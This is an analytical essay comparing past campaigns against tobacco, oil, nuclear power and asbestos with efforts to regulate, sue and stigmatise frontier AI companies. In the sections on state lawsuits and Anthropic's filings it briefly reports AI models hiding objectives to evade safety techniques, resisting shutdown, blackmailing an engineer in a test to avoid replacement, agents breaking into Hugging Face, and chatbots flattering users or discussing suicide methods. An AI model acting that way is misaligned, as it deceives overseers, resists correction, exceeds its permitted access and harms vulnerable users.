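If the warnings are marketing, they seem to work only on some customers. Catherina Gioino argues in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* (Fortune, 2026) that they impress investors and corporate buyers but alarm everyone else. Airlines stopped advertising their safety long ago because it made passengers think of crashes. She cites a Gallup survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 said that AI does more harm than good. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, replies that people distrust AI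 because it has not yet delivered the benefits the industry promised, and the polls do not show which of them is right.

A company could have all of these motives, and only internal documents could show which one mattered most. The motive may not matter much to a campaign, because the campaign cannot accuse the companies of hiding the possibility of extinction. It therefore lacks the kind of revelation that did so much damage to the tobacco industry.

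A company may still turn out to have concealed what it knew about a particular model or accident. Two frontier AI developers have also used the older approach to defend other products. Kayser-Bril notes that when Meta and Google's YouTube were accused in 2026 of designing addictive services, their experts argued that the evidence was too weak.

### Governing AI without the companies

Gilmore and colleagues say that people misunderstand Article 5.3 as a rule about tobacco. They see the conflict as one between a company's duty to make profits and a government's duty to the public, and think a product's danger only determines how much damage the conflict can do. If so, no AI company should help write rules that affect its sales. But this argument applies to every industry, including ones that governments consult daily with tolerable results. The guidelines on Article 5.3 also rest on the principle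 that tobacco products are lethal. Health ministries would be happy to see cigarette sales disappear, while few governments want that to happen to AI.

Excluding industry from policymaking is also harder in practice for AI than it was for tobacco. Doctors learned that smoking kills by studying patients, without help from cigarette companies, but outsiders have a much harder time finding out what an unreleased model can do.

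Even in tobacco, though, governments turned to the industry when they wanted to change the product. Around 1970, the US National Cancer Institute was trying to develop a less hazardous cigarette. It invited tobacco companies onto the planning committee because, as *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* explains, they had expertise it lacked. Decades later, an expert committee advising the Food and Drug Administration on supposedly safer products let the companies present their views. According to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute*, Philip Morris had asked to take part, arguing that all stakeholders should. The companies were satisfied with the committee's report and planned to use it.

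How much a government needs an industry's knowledge thus depends on what it is trying to do. To make models safer, it needs people who understand how the companies train and test them. To limit the size of training runs, it would need less inside help, since inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use without knowing much about the model. Someone would still have to decide where to set the limit, and the companies often have the best evidence for that.

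Governments can build some expertise of their own. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, employs researchers who test new models before release. But it depends largely on companies giving it access voluntarily, and a company that disliked its findings could give it less.

American policy has moved further from the tobacco model. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on superintelligence, the Associated Press reported. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Article 5.3 would require a health ministry to refuse such an agreement with a tobacco company, both because it is a partnership and because it is unenforceable. Britain's experience with cigarettes suggests that voluntary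 promises can delay legislation for decades, but it is too early to say that the accord has done so. Excluding companies from drafting policy would not stop them from spending money on elections.

Outside evaluators who work inside the companies might give policymakers the knowledge they need without a partnership with industry. Amodei proposed this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to it, and Altman said OpenAI would too. Such evaluators could see test results that a company would never publish. But if the company chooses them, pays them and can ask them to leave, they may come to resemble the scientists on the tobacco committee, who were often distinguished but had little power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. An AI evaluator whom a government appointed, and who could publish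 without the company's permission, would fit the Article 5.3 guidelines fairly well, since the guidelines allow contact with industry when regulation strictly requires it.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to summarize research for governments. Its 40 members serve as individuals and must declare their financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. The founding resolution bars UN employees and allows no more than two members from any one organization, but it does not bar people who work for AI companies. Disclosure may be enough for a panel that only reviews evidence. A UN body that decided which models companies may train would need a stricter rule, and the UN would then have to find experts who had neither worked for the companies nor taken their money. Abdalla and Abdalla's research, which Casper and colleagues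 cite, suggests that most academic computer scientists would not qualify.

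## Lawsuits and the forced disclosure of internal documents

An opponent in an American lawsuit can demand an AI company's internal emails, memos and test results, whereas an evaluator inside the company sees only what it agrees to show. A judge can punish a company that withholds these documents. This stage, called discovery, usually starts in earnest only after a judge has decided that the complaint describes a valid legal claim, so companies fight hard to get cases dismissed before then. Even after discovery, most documents stay secret under a protective order. The public sees them if a lawyer quotes them in a filing, shows them to a jury or persuades the judge to unseal them. Campaigners can then use them if somebody has made them searchable.

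The tobacco companies' documents went through every one of these steps, but it took more than forty years.

### Forty years of failed suits

Smokers began suing cigarette companies in 1954. By the early 1990s they had filed about 800 suits, and the industry had not paid any damages.

Tobacco companies first argued that nobody could have known cigarettes caused cancer. In 1960 a Miami jury found that cigarettes had caused Edwin Green's lung cancer, but also that American Tobacco could not have foreseen it. Congress then required warnings on cigarette packs from 1966, which gave the companies a better defence, that smokers who had read the warning had chosen the risk. In 1988 a New Jersey jury found Rose Cipollone, who had died of lung cancer, 80 percent responsible for her illness. It awarded her husband $400,000 on a narrower claim about advertising, but an appeals court overturned the award.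 In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that the federal labelling law blocked many claims that the companies should have warned smokers better, but left room for fraud claims.

The companies also outspent the plaintiffs. A lawyer for R.J. Reynolds wrote in 1988 that the company had won by making the other side spend all its money. Cipollone's lawyers obtained many internal documents but gave up after nine years and several million dollars.

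### A paralegal in Louisville

The most damaging early documents came from a leak. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a Louisville law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, secretly copied about 4,000 pages while sorting the company's files. In one from 1963, the company's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, wrote that "we are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". The New York Times reported on the papers in May 1994, three weeks after the cigarette executives' denials to Congress.

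A sender who called himself "Mr. Butts" also mailed a box of the papers to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. Brown & Williamson sued the university to get them back. The courts refused, and in July 1995 the university put the papers online.

The leak made discovery more productive, because lawyers now knew what kind of documents to ask for. It also made judges less likely to believe the companies had nothing to hide.

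### Why the states did better than smokers

Mississippi sued the industry in May 1994, and more than 40 states eventually followed. They sought to recover the money they had spent on treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for the poor. Because the plaintiffs were states rather than smokers, the companies could not easily tell a jury that the plaintiffs had chosen the risk. States also hired private law firms that worked for a share of the winnings and could afford years of litigation, which removed the advantage that R.J. Reynolds had boasted about.

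The tobacco companies feared a trial because of the states' combined money, political authority and incriminating evidence, not because the states had found the right legal argument. No state ever won a verdict with that argument, and some judges threw out parts of the claims. Union health funds made much the same argument, and federal appeals courts dismissed most of their cases because the funds' losses were too indirect. Economists also pointed out that smokers die younger and pay cigarette taxes, so their net cost to a state might be small.

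### Minnesota's demand for documents

Minnesota's attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, wanted the documents at least as much as the money. His lawyers obtained more than 30 million pages, along with the companies' own indexes, which were needed to search them. The companies claimed that many of the most sensitive papers were protected as confidential communications with their lawyers. That protection does not cover advice that helps a client commit fraud, and the judge ordered the companies to hand over about 39,000 such documents. In April 1998 the US Supreme Court refused to block the order.

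The trial lasted more than three months. The companies settled on May 8, 1998, just before the jury was due to decide the case. They agreed to pay Minnesota about $6.1 billion and to keep a warehouse of the documents in Minneapolis open to the public for ten years.

Three other states had already settled separately, and the remaining 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement in November 1998. The agreement limited marketing and required the companies to pay $206 billion over 25 years and put documents from the state cases on public websites. In return, the states gave up their past claims and many future ones.

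The agreement also provided about $1.7 billion over a decade for the American Legacy Foundation, which sponsored the "truth" advertisements that drew on the companies' own statements. The companies won a clause that barred the foundation from "vilification" of any company. Lorillard later accused the foundation of breaking it, but Delaware's Supreme Court ruled for the foundation in 2006. In 2001 the foundation gave the University of California, San Francisco, $15 million of the settlement money for a permanent online archive, which now holds more than 14 million documents.

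### The racketeering judgment

The federal government's own case mattered because settlements don't establish guilt. The Justice Department sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under a racketeering law written for organized crime. After a trial of about nine months without a jury, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in August 2006 that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. Her opinion was well over 1,600 pages long and relied heavily on the internal documents. An appeals court upheld most of it in 2009.

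The punishment was comparatively mild. The government had sought $280 billion of past profits, but an appeals court had ruled that the racketeering law allowed only orders to prevent future violations. Kessler banned labels such as "light" and ordered the companies to publish corrections. The companies argued over the wording for so long that the first corrections did not appear in newspapers and on television until November 2017.

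### Climate suits stuck before trial

State and local governments have tried to do the same to oil companies. In 2018 the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor Energy over the costs of climate change. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Cert Grant in Climate Case* (2026) lists their claims, which include public nuisance, conspiracy and unjust enrichment and rest partly on advertising that allegedly misled the public. The companies deny wrongdoing, according to Reuters' *US Supreme Court to hear Exxon and Suncor bid* (2026). Estimates of the number of similar suits range from more than 30, in Woodruff's *Will Boulder's climate lawsuit proceed?* (2026), to nearly 60, in Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Justices Skeptical of Big Oil Bid* (2026).

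The US Supreme Court accepted the Boulder case in February 2026 and heard arguments on October 5. It had turned away five earlier requests from the industry and its allies, according to *The Supreme Court will hear a climate deception case against Big Oil* (2026) by the Center for Climate Integrity, a campaign group. The companies argue that pollution crossing state borders is a federal matter. The National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder County* explains that they read earlier rulings as barring a state harmed by pollution from applying its own law to emissions from elsewhere. Boulder replies that it is suing over deception and is not trying to regulate emissions.

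Justice Elena Kagan asked why the tobacco and opioid suits could go ahead if Boulder's could not. The companies' lawyer, Kannon Shanmugam, answered that tobacco had involved "a more traditional misrepresentation claim" and people whom the product had injured directly. He has a point about injury. A smoker's cancer comes from the cigarettes he smoked, while Boulder's wildfires have many causes, and most of the carbon dioxide in the air did not come from Exxon or Suncor. But Kagan was right that Boulder's complaint is full of alleged misrepresentations.

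Woodruff thought the conservative majority sounded broadly sympathetic to the companies, while Common Dreams, which favours the plaintiffs, described justices of both camps as skeptical of the companies. Justice Samuel Alito withdrew from the case, so the Court could split 4–4. A tie would leave in place a Colorado ruling that allows the suit to continue, as would a finding that the case came to the Court too early. A broad ruling for the companies could end many of the other suits, according to Aspen Public Radio's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (2026). The Court will probably not rule before spring 2027, according to KSUT's *SCOTUS hears arguments on whether Colorado or federal court should hear Boulder* (2026).

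Discovery in these cases has so far added little to what the public knows. Boulder's suit has not reached trial after eight years. Honolulu, which filed a similar suit, could start demanding documents and questioning executives under oath in January 2025, when the Supreme Court declined to stop the case (Colorado Public Radio, *Boulder lawsuit seeking to make oil companies pay for climate change*, 2025). Journalists, academics and congressional committees found most of the famous Exxon papers without help from these suits.

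Forced disclosure helps a campaign only if the documents are damaging. In one climate case against Exxon, New York's attorney general collected millions of pages and accused the company of telling investors that it used one estimate of future carbon costs while using a lower one internally. The judge ruled for Exxon on every count in December 2019, noting that the state had produced no investor who claimed to have been misled.

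### News publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft

The clearest AI example of documents emerging through discovery is a copyright lawsuit. The New York Times, Mother Jones and other publishers accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of copying their articles without permission to train language models. On September 4, 2026, they filed an 84-page brief that quotes internal messages and documents from both companies. The originals remain under seal, and the publishers have asked the judge to release them.

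Mother Jones published a selection of the disclosed documents. Brent Hecht, Microsoft's director of applied science, used the phrase "the largest theft of labor in human history" and warned of a "doom loop" in which AI ruins the publishers it depends on. When a colleague told OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about a way around the Times' paywall, Brockman replied "ah nice". OpenAI's own expert searched 20 million ChatGPT responses for strings of 25 words that also appeared in Mother Jones articles, and found more than 400,000.

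A plaintiff chose these quotations. In one document, which Mother Jones presents as a confession, the writer predicts that millions of people "will soon consider" the copying an "astonishing theft". That is less damaging than if he had called it theft himself. The 25-word matches include cases where ChatGPT and the magazine quoted the same third party. The publishers also say that OpenAI tried to hide evidence by building a filter that stopped ChatGPT from reproducing text only when it came from organizations that had sued the company. A company might equally install such a filter because its lawyers told it to stop doing what it was being sued for.

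The remarks give campaigners an insider who describes his industry's conduct more harshly than its press office would. The tobacco companies' critics valued such insiders highly. But none of this is a finding that the companies broke the law, and it does not concern the dangers of AI.

### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

Families have also sued AI companies over the suicides of teenagers. Megan Garcia sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of Character.AI's chatbots, killed himself. The judge allowed most of her claims to proceed in 2025, and both companies agreed to settle with her and other families in January 2026. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding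 in them. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use.

That last argument resembles the tobacco companies' claim that smokers chose the risk, but it is weaker when the person harmed is a child. The Raines found the conversations on their son's phone, so unlike tobacco plaintiffs, they could publish the most disturbing material without discovery. Discovery could still show what OpenAI's staff knew about such conversations and whether they weakened safeguards to keep people using the product.

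*The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 20 suits against OpenAI were pending by June 2026. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners have filed about sixteen of the California cases, and courts there have combined many of these into one proceeding. Bernard and Hendrix expect four suits filed on October 14 to join it (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Combining cases lets many families share the cost of discovery, which individual smokers could rarely do. Proving that a chatbot caused a particular suicide is still difficult, because a jury would have to decide what a troubled person would have done without it.

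### Nine states against OpenAI

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleges that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that drove users to suicide and helped people who carried out mass shootings. He also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. In September he asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI answered that it had already paused training its most capable models and that rules should apply to the whole industry. The judge had not ruled by mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

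On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia separately sued OpenAI in their own courts. The states share lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main accusation is that OpenAI deceived parents and others by telling them ChatGPT was safe when it was not. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and of making its models flattering so that people come to depend on them. They cite OpenAI's own account of how its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and Iowa makes a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents. The evidence is mostly public statements, reported incidents and whistleblower testimony.

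The states want fines and an order that would stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. That order goes far beyond the deception the states allege. A judge who finds that OpenAI misled parents could easily order the company to correct its advertising and protect children better, but would need another reason to decide how it may do research. Iowa's claim about testing comes closest to providing that reason.

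These suits nevertheless have the best chance of repeating the tobacco sequence. Consumer-protection laws usually let a state demand penalties without proving that the product injured each customer, so the states avoid the causation problem in the families' cases. Nine state courts may also rule differently on discovery, and a single judge could make OpenAI's documents public by ordering disclosure and allowing publication, as Minnesota's judge did in the tobacco case.

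### A suit to freeze frontier development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They want a court order to stop the companies from developing more advanced models. One of their lawyers, Matthew Platkin, sued oil companies for climate deception when he was New Jersey's attorney general. A judge dismissed that case in 2025.

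Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with incidents that were already public and statements by the companies' leaders. It cites Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably end the world, Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The nonprofits write that the defendants are "not wrong" about such dangers.

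California's Unfair Competition Law allows courts to stop unlawful or unfair business practices but not to award damages. The nonprofits argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the health or safety of the community. The law also requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, which is hard to show when the main harm at issue is human extinction. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization can qualify by spending staff time on fighting the practice, so the nonprofits may meet this requirement. They would still have to persuade a single judge to halt an industry worth trillions of dollars because of harm that has mostly not happened.

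The companies had not answered the suit in court when it became public, and it has not led to the disclosure of any internal documents. If the judge lets the case continue, discovery could help the nonprofits more than the order they are asking for, which they will probably not get.

### Anthropic's warnings to investors

Yeaman wrote his sentence about selling an addictive drug in a confidential memo, whereas Anthropic put the most alarming statements about its business in public filings with the US government. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 10, is the latest version of the document it must publish before selling shares. The company plans to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion.

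In the original version of its S-1 filing, dated October 26, Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's admission that newer models are better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline". Anthropic also wrote that models could resist shutdown or resort to blackmail. It doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover the damage from a catastrophic incident, a passage the nonprofits now cite against it. The risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

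Frontier companies also publish system cards, reports on how a new model behaved in safety tests. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 described the model threatening, in a test scenario, to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. It is hard to imagine Philip Morris volunteering the results of its mouse experiments to its customers.

A company discloses risks in its prospectus partly to protect itself. American securities law makes it liable for important omissions, so its lawyers put in every danger they can think of. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else and wants a second prospectus for the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi thinks Anthropic played the danger down, mentioning extinction briefly and treating control of its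 models as a fairly ordinary problem. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic added text on AI safety a week after the first version.

A federal appeals court held in 2021 that Alphabet might have misled investors by describing a data leak as a possibility when it had already found one. In a lawsuit against an AI company, discovery could show whether the company described a problem as only possible after its engineers had already seen it.

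### Fraud, negligence and nuisance

Whether an admission helps or hurts a company depends on who is suing and for what.

Fraud requires a false or misleading statement. A company that has openly warned of extinction has a good defence against a charge of hiding that danger, but it can still be liable for false reassurances about narrower risks. If OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was suitable for teenagers while its staff knew otherwise, Altman's remarks about extinction would be no defence. This is presumably why Florida and the eight other states focus on claims about everyday safety.

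Negligence does not require a lie. A plaintiff must show that the company owed him reasonable care, failed to take it and thereby injured him. An admission makes it nearly impossible to argue, as American Tobacco did in 1960, that nobody could have foreseen the harm. It does not prove that the company was careless. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand suggested a test that law students still learn, under which someone is negligent if he fails to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

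cost of the precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion. The expected loss is $10 trillion, but if the company's rivals would carry on regardless, a pause might lower the probability only to 9.99 percent. The expected benefit would then be $10 billion, and a pause that cost $20 billion would fail Hand's test. By suing five developers together, the nonprofits weaken the excuse that rivals would carry on, although no California court can stop a Chinese company.

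Negligence law also generally compensates people only for injuries that have happened. A court could make OpenAI pay for a death or a hacked computer, but a plaintiff cannot collect damages for a small share of the harm from a global catastrophe that might happen.

Public nuisance fits the admissions better because courts can order a defendant to stop. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing that it poisoned children. Proof of what they knew was essential, and AI companies have supplied much of the equivalent proof themselves. But judges disagree about how far nuisance law extends. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment because it did not think nuisance law should cover the sale of a legal product. A case about future harm from AI would also differ from the lead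 paint case, because the paint had already poisoned many children.

A warning can protect a company from people who accept the risk, as cigarette labels did. Someone who buys Anthropic's shares after reading 93 pages of warnings will struggle to sue over a danger disclosed there, and a business customer who signs a contract may be in a similar position. Warnings don't protect the company from a bystander, such as a hospital that never used the model but whose computers the model attacked. The states that sued cigarette makers in the 1990s were also bystanders. The future plaintiffs most likely to succeed against frontier AI companies may therefore be governments and third parties that bought nothing from them.

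If campaigners use Amodei's frank statements as evidence in lawsuits, other executives' lawyers will tell them to say less, and campaigners might lose some of the information they rely on. Laws that require safety disclosures limit this effect, but a company can comply with them in bland language.

### Settlements that keep the files closed

Tobacco documents reached the public because Minnesota refused to settle for money alone. Kentucky, by contrast, settled a suit against Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, for $24 million in 2015 and agreed to destroy its copies of the company's documents. The court's copies stayed sealed while the news site STAT fought for access, and a deposition of Richard Sackler, whose family owned Purdue, came out only in 2019. By then tens of thousands more Americans had died of overdoses. Later opioid settlements required companies to publish documents,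 and a large archive of the industry's papers now exists.

Families suing chatbot makers face the same choice with less power. A grieving parent may need the money or want to avoid a trial, and a company will pay more to keep its emails private. Character.AI did not disclose the terms of its settlements, which let it avoid a trial where lawyers could have shown its internal messages to a jury. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors in 2025 also ended their copyright case before trial, but the judge had already published a detailed ruling that the company had downloaded millions of pirated books.

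Judges can refuse to keep court records secret, but they have much less control over documents that were never filed in court. The most likely way to get a public archive of AI companies' internal documents is for a state attorney general to make one a condition of settling. None of the nine attorneys general suing OpenAI is known to have demanded one.

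## Harm in normal use against broad usefulness

Even a complete archive of embarrassing documents might not turn people against a product that they use every day. This is the usual objection to taking tobacco as a model for AI:

1. Cigarettes harm people who use them as intended.
2. AI mostly helps people who use it as intended.
3. People do not condemn what they rely on.
4. Therefore, campaigners cannot stigmatize AI as they stigmatized tobacco.

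The first premise is true, since smoking kills about half the people who never quit. The other two are weaker. The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that campaigners can stigmatize an industry only if its product does harm in normal use.

### Normal use and rare disasters

Nuclear power is a counterexample to that assumption. A reactor that works as intended harms almost nobody, and its electricity is as useful as any other. Yet *Categorical Stigma and Firm Disengagement*, a study of the American nuclear power industry from 1970 to 2000, treats nuclear power as a stigmatized category and tries to predict which companies will abandon a stigmatized activity and which will only defend it. After 1978, American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades. Rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand explain much of this, since orders had collapsed before the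 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Fear played a clearer role in Italy, which voted against nuclear power in 1987, a year after the Chernobyl disaster, and closed its plants.

People can therefore reject a useful technology because they fear a rare catastrophe, which is also what opponents of superintelligence fear. But Hiroshima and Chernobyl made the dangers of nuclear power vivid. Nuclear power was also easy to give up, because a household can't tell whether its electricity came from uranium or coal, whereas someone who lost access to ChatGPT would notice at once.

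The second premise, that AI mostly helps, is probably true of the people who use it. Britain's Office for National Statistics found in June 2026 that 36 percent of adults expected AI to benefit them and 27 percent did not. But only 13 percent thought AI brings more benefits than risks, while 38 percent thought it brings more risks than benefits. So at least 23 percent of adults expected AI to benefit them but did not think its benefits outweigh its risks.

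The phrase "used as intended" accounts only for the user, but normal use can also harm other people. An employer who buys AI to do the work of ten clerks is using it as the seller intends, and the clerks lose their jobs. Smoking bans spread after researchers showed in the 1980s that cigarette smoke harms people nearby, and smokers' enjoyment did not justify the harm to bar workers. The harm that campaigners fear from superintelligence could begin even before a model has customers, while a company is still building and testing it.

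### Fossil fuels as the hard case

The campaign against fossil fuels tests the third premise, that people do not condemn what they rely on. Almost everyone who signed a divestment petition also travelled by car or plane and heated their home. In December 2024, YouGov's *Industry Evaluations* asked Americans about 23 industries. Oil and gas drew 54 percent negative answers and 39 percent positive, a poor result for an industry the whole country depends on. AI did about as badly, with 49 percent negative and 37 percent positive. Tobacco did much worse, with 77 percent negative and 15 percent positive.

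Campaigners evidently managed to stigmatize oil companies even though oil is useful, but its usefulness may have limited the stigma. Four in ten Americans still viewed oil and gas positively, and the companies remained profitable.

Fossil fuels are also a weaker precedent for AI than they first appear. Burning petrol releases carbon dioxide, so every driver contributes a little to the damage the campaign opposes. Asking a chatbot to draft a letter uses some electricity, but it does not make superintelligence more likely, except by helping to fund the next training run. McKibben's case against the fossil-fuel industry's normal product therefore does not apply to most of what AI companies now sell.

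### What users think of AI companies

The best evidence on whether reliance protects AI companies comes from a British survey that YouGov published in autumn 2026. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reports that 59 percent of respondents had an unfavourable opinion of AI companies, compared with 64 percent for social media companies, 54 percent for energy utilities, 52 percent for arms manufacturers and 50 percent for Big Tech. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* describes tobacco and gambling companies as "far more unpopular" still.

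The result for arms manufacturers is surprising if harm in normal use is what makes an industry disreputable, because a missile that works as intended kills people. Perhaps Britons consider arms necessary after years of war in Ukraine but don't see why they need AI.

Opinions of the companies differed much more by how often people used AI than by political party or sex. Daily users were the only group in which more people had a favourable opinion (41 percent) than an unfavourable one (34 percent). The unfavourable share was 52 percent among weekly users, 55 percent among people who use AI less often, 69 percent among those who had given it up and 76 percent among those who had never used it.

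YouGov found that Britons who use AI more are more likely to think well of AI companies, but the cause could run in either direction. People may try a chatbot, find it helpful and think better of its maker. Or people who already distrust AI companies may avoid their products. A third factor, such as a job in which AI saves a lot of time, could also produce both.

Some evidence suggests that attitudes change use. In September 2026, the polling firm Opinium found that almost one in four Britons said they had stopped using AI or cut down because of warnings that it could threaten humanity, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Most of them had only cut down, and people don't report their own habits very reliably. In October, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half the country still used AI every week.

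The evidence that use improves attitudes is weaker. If use improved them strongly, approval should have risen as AI spread. But about 40 percent of Britons seem to have viewed companies that create AI models unfavourably when YouGov asked in January 2025, and 59 percent did less than two years later. Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* also reports that Americans have cooled towards AI as they have become more familiar with it. Bad news may have outweighed good experiences. Young adults, who are probably among the heaviest users of generative AI, also fit the theory poorly. TechRadar's *Nearly half of us wish we could just click our fingers* describes a YouGov survey in which 42 percent of British adults, and 55 percent of those aged 18 to 24, would get rid of generative AI altogether if they could.

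I expect both effects are real, but only a survey that followed the same people as they started or stopped using AI could show which is larger.

If using AI makes people approve of it, campaigners have to act before adoption spreads much further, but if approval leads people to use AI, campaigners can reduce use by changing attitudes.

### Dislike without boycott

People often dislike companies that they cannot do without. In YouGov's *Survey Results* (June 2026), 62 percent of Britons had an unfavourable opinion of the utilities that supply their water and energy. The third premise is therefore false as a claim about dislike, but it is more plausible as a claim about stigma. Only 27 percent were *very* unfavourable to utilities, compared with 63 percent for tobacco, and no student union refuses money from water companies on principle.

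The same survey shows that people will support restrictions on a product they use heavily. Among those who spend less than half an hour a day on social media, 67 percent had an unfavourable opinion of social media companies, compared with 36 percent of those who spend more than four hours. Yet 66 percent of these heaviest users wanted to ban accounts for children under 16. This is a fairly easy test, because the ban would take nothing away from adults. But a limit on training more powerful AI models would also let users keep the ones they already have.

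Boycotts require more of people. In February 2026, when OpenAI reported about 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, a campaign called QuitGPT gained attention by asking people to cancel their subscriptions. Its organizers objected to a large political donation by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Many more people joined at the end of the month, when OpenAI agreed to supply models to the American military. The analytics company Sensor Tower estimated that the number of Americans deleting the ChatGPT app nearly quadrupled from one day to the next.

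A one-day jump does not show how many people stayed away. Many of them also seem to have switched to Claude, whose downloads rose sharply the same weekend. Claude's maker, Anthropic, trains models as powerful as OpenAI's, so the boycott looks like a judgment on one company's conduct rather than a stigma on frontier AI. Because users can easily switch chatbots, a boycott can punish a company without reducing AI use.

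### How arms makers dilute stigma

A company can also protect itself by selling other kinds of products. Vergne (2012), in *Stigmatized Categories and Public Disapproval of Organizations*, studied why some companies in the global arms industry drew more public disapproval than others between 1996 and 2007. Vergne found that membership in a stigmatized category did not automatically bring disapproval, because belonging to several categories diluted the stigma. People judge a company by the categories they put it in, so if an arms maker also makes airliners and power turbines, some of their attention goes to those.

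Vergne also found that companies could reduce disapproval through their choice of customers as well as industries. Dilution depends on which category people have in mind. An airliner business helps an arms maker less when a war has put its bombs in the news. An earlier version of *Stigmatized Categories and Public Disapproval of Organizations* adds that the attacks of September 11, 2001, dramatically changed the categories people used to judge arms producers. Events outside an industry's control can therefore undo a campaign's work or have the same effect as a campaign.

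By this logic, Google and Microsoft are better protected than OpenAI and Anthropic. Most people know Google for its search engine and Microsoft for its office software, whereas the other two sell little except AI. The attacks on DuPont in the 1930s show that having other businesses does not protect a company completely, but Vergne's results suggest that it helps. GlobeScan's *Why AI Companies Face Uneven Societal Trust across Markets* is consistent with this. In Britain and the United States, the public ranks technology and computer companies near the top of all sectors for their contribution to society and AI companies well below them, which gives AI developers good reason to call themselves technology companies.

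Companies can also leave a stigmatized industry. Durand and Vergne (2015), in *Asset divestment as a response to media attacks in stigmatized industries*, found that arms companies were more likely to sell arms businesses after media attacks, including attacks on their peers. Criticism of OpenAI might likewise make another company nervous about its AI business. But a conglomerate can sell a missile factory and keep its other divisions intact, whereas Google has built AI into its search engine and could not sell one without damaging the other.

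The label "AI" covers software that reads cancer scans, translates menus and makes fake pornography, so people who hate the pornography can blame its maker and keep using the other products. A campaign against AI as a whole would have to overcome good associations that a campaign against one harmful part of the field would not face.

### Leaded petrol and asbestos

Campaigners have succeeded against a harmful part of a useful industry. From the 1920s, oil companies added a lead compound to petrol to stop engines from knocking. In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey. Newspapers called the additive "loony gas", and New York City banned it. The manufacturer suspended sales for about a year, until a federal committee found no good reason for a ban. Leaded petrol then spread around the world.

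The second attempt drew on better science. In Britain, the Campaign for Lead-Free Air, founded in 1982, publicized evidence that lead damages children's intelligence. The government agreed to move to unleaded petrol in April 1983, the same day a royal commission recommended it. American regulators had started earlier, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet pollution limits, so stigma explains only part of the change. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. Nobody had to give up driving, and the oil companies sold unleaded fuel from the same refineries.

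Builders and shipyards used asbestos widely because it does not burn. In 1964 the New York doctor Irving Selikoff published evidence that insulation workers were dying of cancer at unusually high rates. Lawyers later found letters from the 1930s in which asbestos executives discussed keeping quiet about the danger. Johns-Manville, the largest American producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, facing about 16,500 lawsuits. As builders switched to other materials, American consumption fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to about 15,000 in 2000, even though a court had overturned most of a federal ban in 1991.

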